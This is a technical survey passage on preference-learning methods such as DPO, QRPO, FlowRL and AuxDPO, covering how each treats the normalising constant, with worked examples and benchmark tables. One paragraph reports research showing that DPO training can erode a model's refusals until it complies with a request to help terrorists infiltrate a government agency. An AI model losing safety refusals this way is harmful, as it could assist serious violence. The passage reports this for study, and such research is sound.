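On average, Ẑ equals Z, but the loss contains the logarithm, and the average of log Ẑ is lower than log Z. In the three-response example, log Z is 1.33, while the average of log Ẑ is 1.10 with one draw and 1.21 with two.

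This follows from Jensen's inequality, which says that the average logarithm of a varying quantity is less than the logarithm of its average. The logarithm flattens as Z grows, so an overestimate of Z raises log Ẑ less than an equally large underestimate lowers it. For instance, estimates of 2.776 and 4.776 average to the true 3.776, but their logarithms average to 1.29, below the true log Z of 1.33. With a single draw, log Ẑ is the reward of that draw, so its average is the reference policy's mean reward of 1.1.

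More draws help in this example, where the bias is roughly −0.21/n. They help much less when β is small and rare high rewards dominate Z. Matrenok's team worked out the noise for rewards that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. When n is large, the standard deviation of β·log Ẑ is about

(β/√n)·√(exp(σ²/β²) − 1).

With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would take more than 10⁴⁰ responses per prompt.

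Reusing the training response as the sample does not work either. As Zhang notes, with one draw, β·log Ẑ equals that response's reward. This makes r − V zero, so a policy that starts at π_ref learns nothing.

### Replacing rewards with quantiles

Matrenok's team avoid the estimate by changing the reward. Their method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), replaces each reward with its quantile under the reference policy:

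q(x,y) = the probability that a response from π_ref scores no higher than y.

If rewards vary continuously, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This holds for every prompt and every reward model, so Z has an exact formula:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β·(exp(1/β) − 1).

QRPO uses q and this constant in the same squared loss as DRO. Before training, it samples between 1 and 20 responses per prompt from the reference model and scores them. The estimated quantile of a training response is the fraction of these samples whose scores it matches or beats. With n samples, the standard deviation of this estimate is at most 0.5/√n, or 0.16 for ten samples, whatever the value of β.

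The constant also predicts which responses training will make more probable. At β = 0.1, β·log Z is 0.77, so only responses in the reference policy's top 23% gain probability. At β = 0.01, only the top 5% do. In a test on a dataset whose preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and whose rejected ones averaged 0.45, the preferred responses became more probable and the rejected ones less probable at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 and below, both became less probable.

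QRPO can compute Z exactly because it optimises a different objective, in which a response's reward is its quantile among the reference model's responses. A response at the 90th percentile gets 0.9 whether it is slightly or vastly better than the median. The resulting optimal policy is close to drawing 1/β + 1 responses from the reference model and keeping the best, which means 11 responses at β = 0.1. Once the trained policy is much better than the reference, nearly all its responses have quantiles close to 1, so the quantiles barely distinguish between them and the reference needs updating.

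The formula also fails when rewards take only a few values. In the three-response example, the quantiles of A, B and C are 0.7, 1 and 0.2. At β = 1, the correct Z for these quantiles is 2.07, but the formula gives 1.72. If a verifier returns only pass or fail, the constant depends on the reference policy's pass rate, so it again differs between prompts. Matrenok's team suggest estimating that rate by counting passes, but they did not test this case.

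Their experiments covered chat and coding, with 225 training runs for each method. For chat, they used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the responses with a fixed opponent's.

| Model and training data | QRPO | DPO | SimPO | REBEL |
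|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 50.6% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 49.8% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 44.4% | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% |

QRPO was clearly ahead with Llama but not with Mistral, where DPO had the higher win rate on both datasets before the correction. On LeetCode programming problems, scored by the share of tests that a solution passed, QRPO reached 32.7%, DPO 30.2%, REBEL 26.1% and SimPO 22.3%. The starting model scored 20.9%.

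The advantage may not come from precise quantiles. On Magpie-Air, where the training responses came from a stronger model, QRPO used one reference response per prompt, so the estimated quantile was 1 if the training response's reward was at least as high as the reference response's, and 0 otherwise. More reference samples changed little because the training responses already scored higher than nearly everything the reference model generated. When the training responses came from the reference model, more samples steadily improved the results.

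Training on scores instead of preferences also reduced length bias. ArmoRM's developers had designed its scores not to favour long answers. But in the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, longer answers had higher implicit rewards after DPO or SimPO, which used only ArmoRM's preferences between responses. QRPO and REBEL, which used the scores, showed no such trend. The study did not include DRO or KTO, so it doesn't show which of the methods for single ratings is best.

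### Minimising over the intercept

Zhang, whose paper dates from autumn 2026, treats V(x) as a free intercept, as in ordinary regression, and solves for the value that makes the squared loss smallest. For a fixed policy, this is the average of what remains after subtracting the log-ratio from the reward. If the responses come from π_ref, it equals

c(x) = E_ref[r] + β·KL(π_ref ‖ π).

This is the earlier formula for β·log Z with the current policy in place of π*. In the example, c starts at 1.1 and reaches 1.329 if training finds the optimal policy. The difference between c and β·log Z during training does not change which policy minimises the loss. With this c, the loss for each prompt is half the variance of r − β·log(π/π_ref), which is zero only if that quantity is the same for every response. π* is the only policy for which that is true.

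The mean and the KL divergence are both averages over all responses to a prompt, so in practice one estimates them from a group of responses. With only one response, the loss is zero for every policy and the model learns nothing. With two, the loss is REBEL's squared difference, up to a constant factor, and with more it is the average of this over all pairs. Richemond and colleagues had tried a version for data with one rated response per prompt, which takes the variance across a batch of different prompts. It improved on the starting model but did worse than DRO with a value network, as one would expect if prompts need different constants.

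Zhang's main proposal is to apply the same step to each token. The reward for a token is its advantage under the policy that generated the data. Advantages average to zero, so the intercept at each position is β times the KL divergence between two next-token distributions, which the models can compute. Zhang proves that the gradient follows from the final score alone. The method needs only one response per prompt and no value network, even if a tool returns random results during the response.

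The token version, however, has a different target. In the two-token example, where aa earns 2, ab earns 0, and ba and bb earn 1, the expected reward under the uniform reference policy is 1 after either first token. Both first tokens therefore have an advantage of zero, and the update leaves them at 50–50. The optimal policy chooses a first 61% of the time, because it then favours aa over ab, which makes a the better first token. Repeated updates would also raise the probability of a, since the second round starts from a policy that already favours aa over ab.

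Several earlier methods are special cases. REBEL is the pairwise form for whole responses. The exact loss of Bellman Policy Optimization (BPO), from September 2026, equals the token version when transitions are deterministic. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) uses a response's win rate as the reward, and GPO uses a preference score. Both match the regression when they use the true normalising constant, but in practice SPPO sets it to 1/2 and GPO sets it to zero.

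Zhang's paper contains no experiments, but there is some evidence from work on reasoning models, where researchers had already used the group average under the name VarGrad. *Beyond Normalization* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the group average with a learned constant on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the group average, the model learned faster and was more accurate on five mathematics benchmarks.

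### A learned constant for reasoning models

The learned constant in that comparison belongs to FlowRL (2025), which trains models on problems with checkable answers. To avoid collapse onto one way of solving a problem, FlowRL aims for the optimal regularised policy, which keeps every correct solution in proportion to its probability under π_ref. It adapts the loss of generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to sample objects in proportion to a reward:

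(log Z_φ(x) + log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x,y)/β)²,

where Z_φ is a small network. Apart from a constant factor, this is DRO's loss with V = β·log Z_φ. The main difference is that FlowRL generates new responses from the policy as it trains.

When responses are sampled from the current policy, an error in the constant makes learning noisier but does not change the average update. The network's target also changes during training, because the best constant for these responses is the current policy's mean reward minus its KL penalty. This value is below β·log Z until the policy is optimal.

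### Computing the constant in advance

*DISA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that training the two networks together lets errors in Z distort the policy and prevents anyone from checking Z separately. The paper points out that the true Z depends only on the reference policy, the reward and β, so a developer can estimate it before training the policy.

A verifier that returns 1 or 0 shows the difficulty. If the reference policy solves a problem with probability p, then

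Z(x) = 1 − p + p·exp(1/β).

DISA uses β = 1/15, so exp(1/β) is about 3.3 million. For a problem that the reference policy solves 1% of the time, log Z is 10.4. But eight samples from that policy will all be wrong 92% of the time, and the estimate of log Z is then zero. (DISA also rescales the rewards, which this calculation ignores.)

The method has three stages:

1. A stronger model writes eight solutions to each problem. Importance sampling, which guided cost learning also uses, corrects for the change of model.
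2. A small network learns to predict the resulting estimates of log Z from the prompt. This smooths out some of the sampling noise.
3. The network is frozen, and the policy trains with FlowRL's loss.

Besides FlowRL, the main baselines were GRPO and its variant GSPO. GRPO compares each response's reward with the average reward of a group of responses to the same problem. The scores below are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks, over eight attempts per problem.

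| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GSPO | FlowRL | DISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.4 | 32.8 | 29.3 | 33.2 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 29.7 | 49.4 | 62.7 | 64.8 | 65.5 |

DISA's lead over FlowRL is small. The same paper reports two averages for DISA on Qwen3-4B-Base, 65.5 and, in a separate comparison with supervised training, 61.3. The difference between them is larger than DISA's lead. The evidence on variety is somewhat stronger. GPT-4o-mini rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how many different strategies appeared in eight solutions to each of 60 competition problems. DISA scored 3.72, FlowRL 3.40, GRPO 3.02 and GSPO 2.97, while the untrained model scored 3.90.

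DISA depends heavily on the stronger model, which had 235 billion parameters in the main experiments. Replacing it with a 4-billion-parameter model lowered the average on Qwen3-4B-Base from 65.5 to 37.1, well below all the baselines. The small network's error on held-out prompts stayed low in both cases. That error measures how well the network predicts the estimates of log Z, so it did not show that the 4-billion-parameter model's estimates were poor.

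Wang and colleagues also prove that, when responses come from the current policy, the optimal policy remains a stationary point despite an error in Z, provided the error depends only on the prompt. This result weakens their case against learning Z during training. The collapse with the weaker model suggests that large errors can still ruin training in practice, probably through noise.

### The constant as a measure of difficulty

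Kim and colleagues found another use for the learned constant. They penalise departures from the policy of the previous step, π_old, instead of a fixed reference. The best intercept is then the mean reward of π_old plus β·KL(π_old ‖ π). With a reward of 1 or 0, the mean reward is the probability that π_old solves the problem, so

pass rate = β·log Z_φ(x) − β·KL(π_old ‖ π).

The policy changes little in one step, and the measured KL term stayed below 0.004. With that term dropped, β·log Z_φ is interpreted as the pass rate.

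This works because Z_φ is a fitted intercept for the current policy, not the true partition function. At the paper's β of 0.05, a problem with a pass rate of 0.5 has a true β·log Z of 0.97. A network that predicted this value exactly would rate the problem as very easy.

The PACED-RL method trains on the problems whose estimated pass rate is closest to one half, where earlier work found that models learn fastest. Predicting the pass rates of all 40,000 problems takes about a tenth of a second in a training step of about five minutes. The method also trains again on correct solutions to problems whose pass rate it predicted badly.

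On five mathematics benchmarks, PACED-RL averaged 32.1% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 29.1% for GRPO and 27.1% for FlowRL. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 40.1%, 37.2% and 36.5%. A method called LILO, which measures pass rates by generating four times as many responses, also reached 40.1% on the larger model.

Much of the gain came from repeating solutions. Without that step, the smaller model averaged 30.2%, about the same as the 30.4% of MoPPS, which estimates pass rates from past attempts. Using the constant to find problems of the right difficulty therefore takes little compute, but is not clearly better than using past attempts.

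FlowRL did worse than GRPO in these experiments but much better in DISA's main test. Both papers used mathematics problems and Qwen models, but the specific models, training problems and length limits differed, so it is unclear how much reasoning models gain from matching the optimal distribution.

The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Data needed | Treatment of the constant | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|
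| KTO | Single responses labelled good or bad | One reference point for the whole batch | Wrong when prompts have different constants |
| DRO | Single scored responses | A value network | Errors in the network shift the policy when the data come from another policy |
| REBEL | Two scored responses per prompt | Cancels | None from the constant |
| Sampled log Z | Many scored reference responses per prompt | Logarithm of an average | Too low on average, and very noisy when β is small |
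| QRPO | Single scored responses, plus 1 to 20 scored reference responses per prompt | Exact formula | Optimises rank instead of the original reward; the formula fails for pass/fail scores |
| Fitted intercept, whole responses | At least two scored responses per prompt | Mean reward plus a KL term | None at the optimum |
| Fitted intercept, tokens | One scored response per prompt | KL divergence at each token | Has a different optimal policy |
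| FlowRL | New scored responses during training | A network trained with the policy | Below the true value until the policy is optimal |
| DISA | Solutions from a stronger model, then new responses | Importance sampling before training | Unreliable if the other model is too weak |
| PACED-RL | New responses scored 1 or 0 | A learned constant, also used as a pass rate | Ignores a small KL term |

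## How limited data and limited models break the identity

Cancelling the normalising constant makes DPO convenient but also removes information, because the loss then fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) point out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that multiplying both probabilities by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. The same is true of IPO. This would not matter if people compared all the responses to a prompt and the policy could take any set of probabilities. In practice, many datasets have one pair per prompt, and a neural network uses the same parameters for every response.

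### Probability on responses nobody judged

Suppose that labellers in the three-response example compare only A and B, and prefer B 73.1% of the time. The DPO loss is lowest when B is 1.63 times as probable as A. The last three policies in the table all satisfy this condition.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.693 | 1.10 |
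| Optimal | 0.360 | 0.587 | 0.053 | 0.582 | 1.33 |
| C unchanged | 0.304 | 0.496 | 0.200 | 0.582 | 1.20 |
| C dominant | 0.038 | 0.062 | 0.900 | 0.582 | −1.00 |

The policy in the last row picks C, the worst response, 90% of the time. It would be optimal if C were worth 5.1 instead of 0, and the data cannot rule this out because nobody judged C. No term in the DPO loss depends on C's probability. Two-stage training also has no labels for C, but its reward model must score C based on what it learned from other responses. The second stage then applies C's KL penalty whenever the policy generates C. Two-stage training would produce the policy in the last row only if the reward model overrated C by about 5 points.

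The starting point and the way the model computes its probabilities determine which of the tied policies DPO reaches. If each response had its own logit, every step would raise B's logit, lower A's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. Training from the reference would then end at the third policy in the table, to three decimal places. But a language model has no separate logit for each response, so a step on one pair can also change the probabilities of responses outside the pair.

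Comparing C with either of the other two responses would resolve the problem here, but a language model has far too many possible responses to compare them all. Jiang and colleagues instead add a term that raises the probability of the reference model's fine-tuning data, which discourages the policy from shifting probability away from that data.

### Why preferred responses often lose probability

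*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks a GPT-2 Medium model during DPO training on 100 pairs from an Anthropic dialogue dataset. Between the first and the thousandth pass through the data, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3. The average for the rejected responses fell further, from −258.9 to −436.9, so the loss improved. A thousand passes is far more than developers normally use, but *ACPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in vision-language models, where the implicit reward of preferred responses rose briefly under DPO and then declined steadily.

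We should expect some decline, because the average implicit reward over responses from the reference policy is −β·KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero when training starts and negative once the two policies differ. Developers often use a model fine-tuned on the preferred responses as π_ref, so those responses resemble its typical outputs, and their average log-probability should fall as the policy moves away from π_ref. This explains an average decline that occurs even under perfect training, but not why a particular good response loses probability to a worse one.

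For that, we need to look at the gradients. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. A small DPO step on the pair changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l.

The first term is the effect of raising the preferred response's probability, and the second is the side effect of lowering the rejected one's. If the gradients point in similar directions and g_l is longer, the second term outweighs the first and the preferred response becomes less probable. This cannot happen when each response has its own logit, so the decrease comes from how the model's parameters link the two responses.

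Noam Razin and colleagues named the effect likelihood displacement. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), they used the model's internal representations to measure how similar the two responses in each pair were, and found that filtering out the most problematic pairs could work better than adding a supervised term for the preferred responses. They also showed that the effect can be harmful. Gemma-2B-it initially refused to list steps for a terrorist organisation to infiltrate a government agency, but DPO training could make it comply by moving probability away from refusals.

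The DPO loss does not specify which outputs gain the lost probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes "squeezing", in which this probability collects on outputs that were already likely under the model. The softmax contributes to this because lowering one logit multiplies the probabilities of all the other outputs by the same factor, so the most probable of them gains the most.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why models can improve despite this. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in a response was typically around −10. A single token at −10 makes the whole response about 22,000 times less probable. A few tokens can therefore cause the fall in a response's total probability while the rest barely change.

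They trace displacement to the missing partition function and add a penalty that is zero when the pair's total probability stays the same:

λ·(log{[π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)] / [π_ref(y_w|x) + π_ref(y_l|x)]})².

In practice, the method uses length-normalised probabilities, because the probability of a long response is tiny and very sensitive to small changes. On the Llama model, the penalty produced relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks.

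In our example, keeping the total of A and B at 0.8 selects the policy that leaves C unchanged. This rules out the policy that puts 90% on C, but it also rules out the optimal one, under which A and B total 0.947. The right total depends on how good the unjudged responses are, so the penalty is a cautious default rather than an estimate of Z(x). ACPO's constraint is more selective, keeping the preferred response's reward fairly steady so that most of the change is in the rejected response's reward. SquaredPO, by Pipano and colleagues, instead changes the penalty for leaving the reference policy.

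### When one response always wins

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, raises a different problem. Suppose that everyone prefers B to A. Bradley–Terry gives a probability of 1 only if the reward difference is infinite. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of B against A by exp(difference/β), which is then infinite for every penalty strength β, so the policy never chooses A.

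Even nearly unanimous preferences weaken the KL penalty. Raising a response's win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the reward difference, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. With β = 0.1, a win rate of 99% makes the optimal policy's odds of producing the preferred response over the other about 10²⁰ times the reference model's.

Small samples often produce unanimous labels. If 80% of people prefer B, the true reward difference is 1.39, but three labellers will all choose B 51% of the time. With a single label per pair, every preference looks unanimous. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, note that some public datasets have this form, and show that the policy minimising the DPO loss is then independent of π_ref for any β. This result assumes that the model can fit every label. If the network cannot tell apart similar pairs with conflicting labels,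 the fitted reward difference stays finite.

Unanimous labels cause more trouble when the total probability of the compared responses is free to change. Suppose annotators always prefer B to A. A policy that gives A a probability of 10⁻¹², B a probability of 10⁻⁶ and C the rest fits these labels very well, because B is a million times as probable as A, but it almost never produces B. According to *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Adam Fisch and colleagues showed that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity and often lead to policies like this one.

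A separate reward model fitted to the same labels also has no finite optimum, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models underfit in practice and that developers often regularise them. If the reward model stops at a difference of 3, the second stage uses 3 as the true difference, and with β = 1 the odds of B against A rise from 0.6 to 12. The KL penalty therefore still limits how far the policy moves from the reference. DPO has no intermediate reward model to underfit, so it lacks this protection.

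IPO avoids the problem because its target difference is finite. If DPO training stops early, β still has an effect, because a policy that stops at a given implicit reward difference is closer to the reference when β is larger.

However, Hu and colleagues prove that DPO and two-stage training with the true reward can have different solutions when training restricts the policy, for example through early stopping or weight decay. They trained a policy with each method on a problem with three responses, using the same weight-decay penalty for both methods. Without the penalty, the two policies were almost identical, and the distance between them grew as the penalty increased. When DPO works well on unanimous labels, the identity alone therefore cannot explain why, and the reason may be how training restricts the policy.

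### When the policy cannot express the reward

More data would solve the problems with unanimous labels and unjudged responses. But *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can fail even with unlimited comparisons that follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

A model with a limited number of parameters can produce only some policies, and so only some implicit rewards. If the true reward is not among them, up to a constant for each prompt, DPO picks the closest one it can express. The measure of closeness is

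Σ n(y,y′)·KL(true choice probability ‖ predicted choice probability),

where the sum runs over pairs and n(y,y′) is the number of times labellers compared y with y′. (Each KL divergence here is between two coin tosses.) The answer therefore depends on which pairs the dataset happens to contain. If the policy could express the true reward, every term could be zero at once and the weights would not matter.

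Their counterexample has three responses with the same rewards as our running example: A is worth 1, B is worth 2 and C is worth 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3, but the policy has only one parameter, θ:

π(A) = e^θ/Z, π(B) = e^(−θ)/Z, π(C) = 1/Z, where Z = 1 + e^θ + e^(−θ).

With β = 1, A's implicit reward minus C's is θ, and B's minus C's is −θ. The true differences are 1 and 2, so matching both would require θ to be both 1 and −2. If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, DPO sets θ close to 1, which makes B, the best response, the least probable. The table shows the result for different datasets.

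| Training | θ | A | B | C | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reference) | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, only A against C | 1.00 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, only A against B | −0.50 | 0.186 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, only B against C | −2.00 | 0.016 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.43 | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
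| Two-stage, with the true reward | −1.00 | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

Training on A against C lowers the policy's average reward and reverses the order of A and B. A few comparisons involving B would not change this much, because the many A–C pairs outweigh them. The reference policy gives all three responses a good probability, so poor coverage is not the cause. Two-stage training with an accurate reward cannot end below the reference on the regularised objective, because θ = 0 is always available.

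The example is artificial, and a real network has billions of parameters instead of one. But a real network still has far more possible responses than parameters, so Gopalan and colleagues expect the true reward to lie outside what the policy can express in most cases. The example cannot show how far outside it lies or whether this matters for a large model, which are empirical questions.

Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. These numbers can absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. Without a constraint, they could fit all the preferences by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore penalises departures from the condition

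Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·δ(y)·∇log π_ref(y|x) = 0,

averaged over prompts. When β is large, the policy stays close to the reference, and adding a δ that satisfies this condition to the reward does not change the two-stage solution.

In the example, the gradients of the log-probabilities at θ = 0 are 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, so the condition requires δ(A) = δ(B). These terms therefore cancel in the difference between A and B, which determines θ. This gives 2θ = −1, or θ = −0.5, however often each pair appears, provided that the comparisons link all three responses. The numbers δ account for the mismatch with C. At β = 1, the two-stage optimum is θ ≈ −1, so the correction is only approximate, but the two solutions converge as β grows.

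Gopalan and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the UltraFeedback preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. The base model answered 25.4% correctly, DPO 27.1%, IPO 31.7% and AuxDPO 39.3%. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. The comparison did not include two-stage training, so it doesn't show that AuxDPO reaches the two-stage solution. The extra variables may also help in other ways, such as absorbing label noise.

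A larger network can express more rewards, but it cannot help when no reward explains the preferences. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this separately. Let f(y₁,y₂) be the logarithm of the odds that people prefer y₁ to y₂. Under Bradley–Terry, f is a difference of rewards, so for any three responses

f(y₁,y₂) + f(y₂,y₃) + f(y₃,y₁) = 0.

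Their "triangle-curl" is the average square of this sum, and it is zero exactly when Bradley–Terry holds. Preferences can violate this condition without being circular. If 73.1% of people prefer B to A, 73.1% prefer A to C and 73.1% prefer B to C, the ranking is consistent, but the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Bradley–Terry would require 88% to prefer B to C. Wills and colleagues prove that increasing the network's capacity can make its approximation error as small as desired, but the error from triangle-curl remains. The limited number of comparisons adds a third source of error. Triangle-curl also causes error in a reward model that gives each response one score, so it is not a reason to prefer two-stage training to DPO.

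### Direct against two-stage training

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) works out when the two approaches agree. It assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, unlimited data and exact optimisation, and judges each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Both reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
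| Policy cannot | Two-stage is at least as good | Either can be better |

The one-parameter example is in the lower left cell. A reward model could learn the values 1, 2 and 0 exactly, and the second stage would then find the best available θ. In the upper right cell, the reward model loses information before policy training begins, but DPO can still fit the preferences. If the reward model can express exactly the same reward differences as the policy's implicit reward, both methods fit the same reward and reach the same policy.

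A reward model only has to score the finished response, but a policy of the same size has to assign the right probability to every token, which depends on the soft value of everything that could follow. Shi and colleagues therefore expect the policy to be the weaker of the two. When both models are restricted, online DPO, which collects new comparisons on the policy's current responses, can sometimes do better than both RLHF and ordinary DPO. When only the policy is restricted, online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO in some cases.

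Yang and colleagues argue for a stricter condition, under which DPO is equivalent to two-stage training only if the optimal policy gives each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Suppose the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.1, B's reward is higher by 1, and β = 1. The optimal odds of B against A are then (0.1/0.7) × e ≈ 0.39, so the optimal policy still chooses A more often. But the policy-to-reward identity does not require the preferred response to be more probable. With enough data and an unrestricted policy, DPO and two-stage training both arrive at odds of 0.39.

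The example shows that a policy can have a low DPO loss and still usually give the worse answer. The loss measures improvement over the reference, so raising the odds of the better answer from 0.14 to 0.39 reduces it. Wills and colleagues define contextual preference accuracy as the share of comparisons in which the policy has shifted the odds towards the preferred response, and they say explicitly that it doesn't establish that the policy's responses are better. Yang's group adds a constraint to make the policy rank the preferred response first. This may be what developers want, but it changes the objective.

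With limited data, the methods can differ even if both models can express what they need. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, studied linear rewards with d_R parameters and log-linear policies with d_P parameters. Apart from logarithmic factors, constants and a term due to the KL penalty, the errors after n comparisons scale as

two-stage: √(d_R/n), DPO: d_P/(β·n).

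With β fixed, quadrupling the data halves the error of two-stage training and quarters that of DPO, but a policy with many parameters or a small β is a disadvantage for DPO. If β is about √(d_P/n), so is DPO's error, and which method has the smaller error then depends on whether the reward or the policy has more parameters. If no linear reward fits, two-stage training has an additional error that more data does not remove, while lowering β can reduce the corresponding term for DPO.

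Shi and colleagues found a gap even when both models have d parameters. In their task, a response has two tokens, and the reward of the first depends on only k of its d features. A reward model can use this sparsity to reach an error of about k·log(d)/n, whereas DPO's error is at least of order d/n. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, k·log(d) is about 69, compared with 1,000 for d, although constants could change the ratio between the errors.

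The difference comes from the soft value. As in our earlier two-token example, a first token that earns no reward can still have a non-zero log-ratio because of the value of the tokens that could follow it. Those future values depend on the reference policy as well as the reward, so a reward that involves only a few features can require a policy that involves nearly all of them.

The better rate for the reward model requires an estimator restricted to k features, which is hard to compute when d is large. Shi and colleagues prove only an error bound of about √(k·log(d)/n) for a practical alternative. Their lower bound for DPO applies when n is at least of order d², and at those sample sizes the practical estimator's guarantee is weaker than d/n. The theory therefore shows that the sparse reward is easier to learn in principle, but not that ordinary reward-model training gains this advantage.

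Their small-scale experiments support a practical advantage. Using GPT-2 Large and between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from a safety dataset, they found that a separate reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as data became scarcer. They also restricted each model in turn, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. Two-stage training did better than online DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, but online DPO did better when they trained only the last layers of the reward model. Online DPO also did better when they restricted both, probably because the reward model was then the weaker one.

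Shi and colleagues find the same pattern in larger studies. Hamish Ivison and colleagues found in 2024 that two-stage training could beat DPO on Tülu 2 models when the reward model was good. Gokul Swamy and colleagues found that online comparisons improved DPO only slightly on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, as one would expect if the policy was the limiting factor. Shi and colleagues also attribute DPO's win over PPO in the original 2023 experiments to a weak reward model. A weak reward model cannot be the whole explanation, because on the film-review task DPO also beat the version of PPO that trained on the true reward.

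## Using a trained model's log-probabilities as a reward

DPO does not train a separate reward model, but a developer can use the trained policy as one. To score a response, the developer runs the prompt and response through the trained model and the reference model, and adds up the log-probabilities that each assigns to the response's tokens. The implicit reward is the trained model's total minus the reference model's, multiplied by β. Neither model has to generate anything. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, with an average log-probability of −1.1 under the trained model and −1.3 under the reference. The log-ratio is 20, so with β = 0.1 the implicit reward is 2.

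Developers use such scores to pick the best of several samples or to label new pairs for another round of DPO. Both uses compare answers to the same prompt. Using the scores to pick the best answers across a whole dataset would not work, because the missing constant β·log Z(x) differs between prompts. An explicit reward model, the separate network trained in the first stage of RLHF, is not clearly more reliable for this purpose. It is also trained on comparisons within prompts, which don't constrain the overall level of its scores on each prompt.

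### Tests against explicit reward models

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same three language models (2 to 7 billion parameters). They trained each reward model on one preference dataset, then tested it on unseen pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The table gives accuracies averaged over the three language models.

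| Training data | Implicit, same dataset | Explicit, same dataset | Implicit, other datasets | Explicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| Anthropic dialogues (HH-RLHF) | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

Implicit and explicit reward models performed similarly on familiar data, but the explicit models did better on other datasets in more than 90% of the runs. The gap also appeared when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the responses changed, to new ones generated with Llama 3 8B.

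A gap of about three points can matter when the scores label new training data. Lin's team started with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model whose length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 had risen from 5.9% to 10.1% after DPO, and gave it two further rounds. In each round, the model wrote eight responses per prompt, and a reward model chose the best and worst as a training pair. The win rate rose to 13.9% with an explicit reward model and to 11.1% with an implicit one. In *AgentRM* (2025), an explicit reward model also guided search on multi-step agent tasks better than an implicit one or a language model prompted to act as a judge.

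### Why the implicit reward generalises differently

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that an implicit reward model can reliably score correct answers above incorrect ones without being able to generate them. This refutes one proposed explanation for why implicit reward models perform poorly, which is that they have to make correct answers more probable in order to reward them, and writing a correct answer is often harder than checking one. The implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, so a model can score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With β = 1 and a margin of 2, that factor is 7.4. If the reference model solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, the trained model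 can distinguish correct answers reliably and still almost never produce one.

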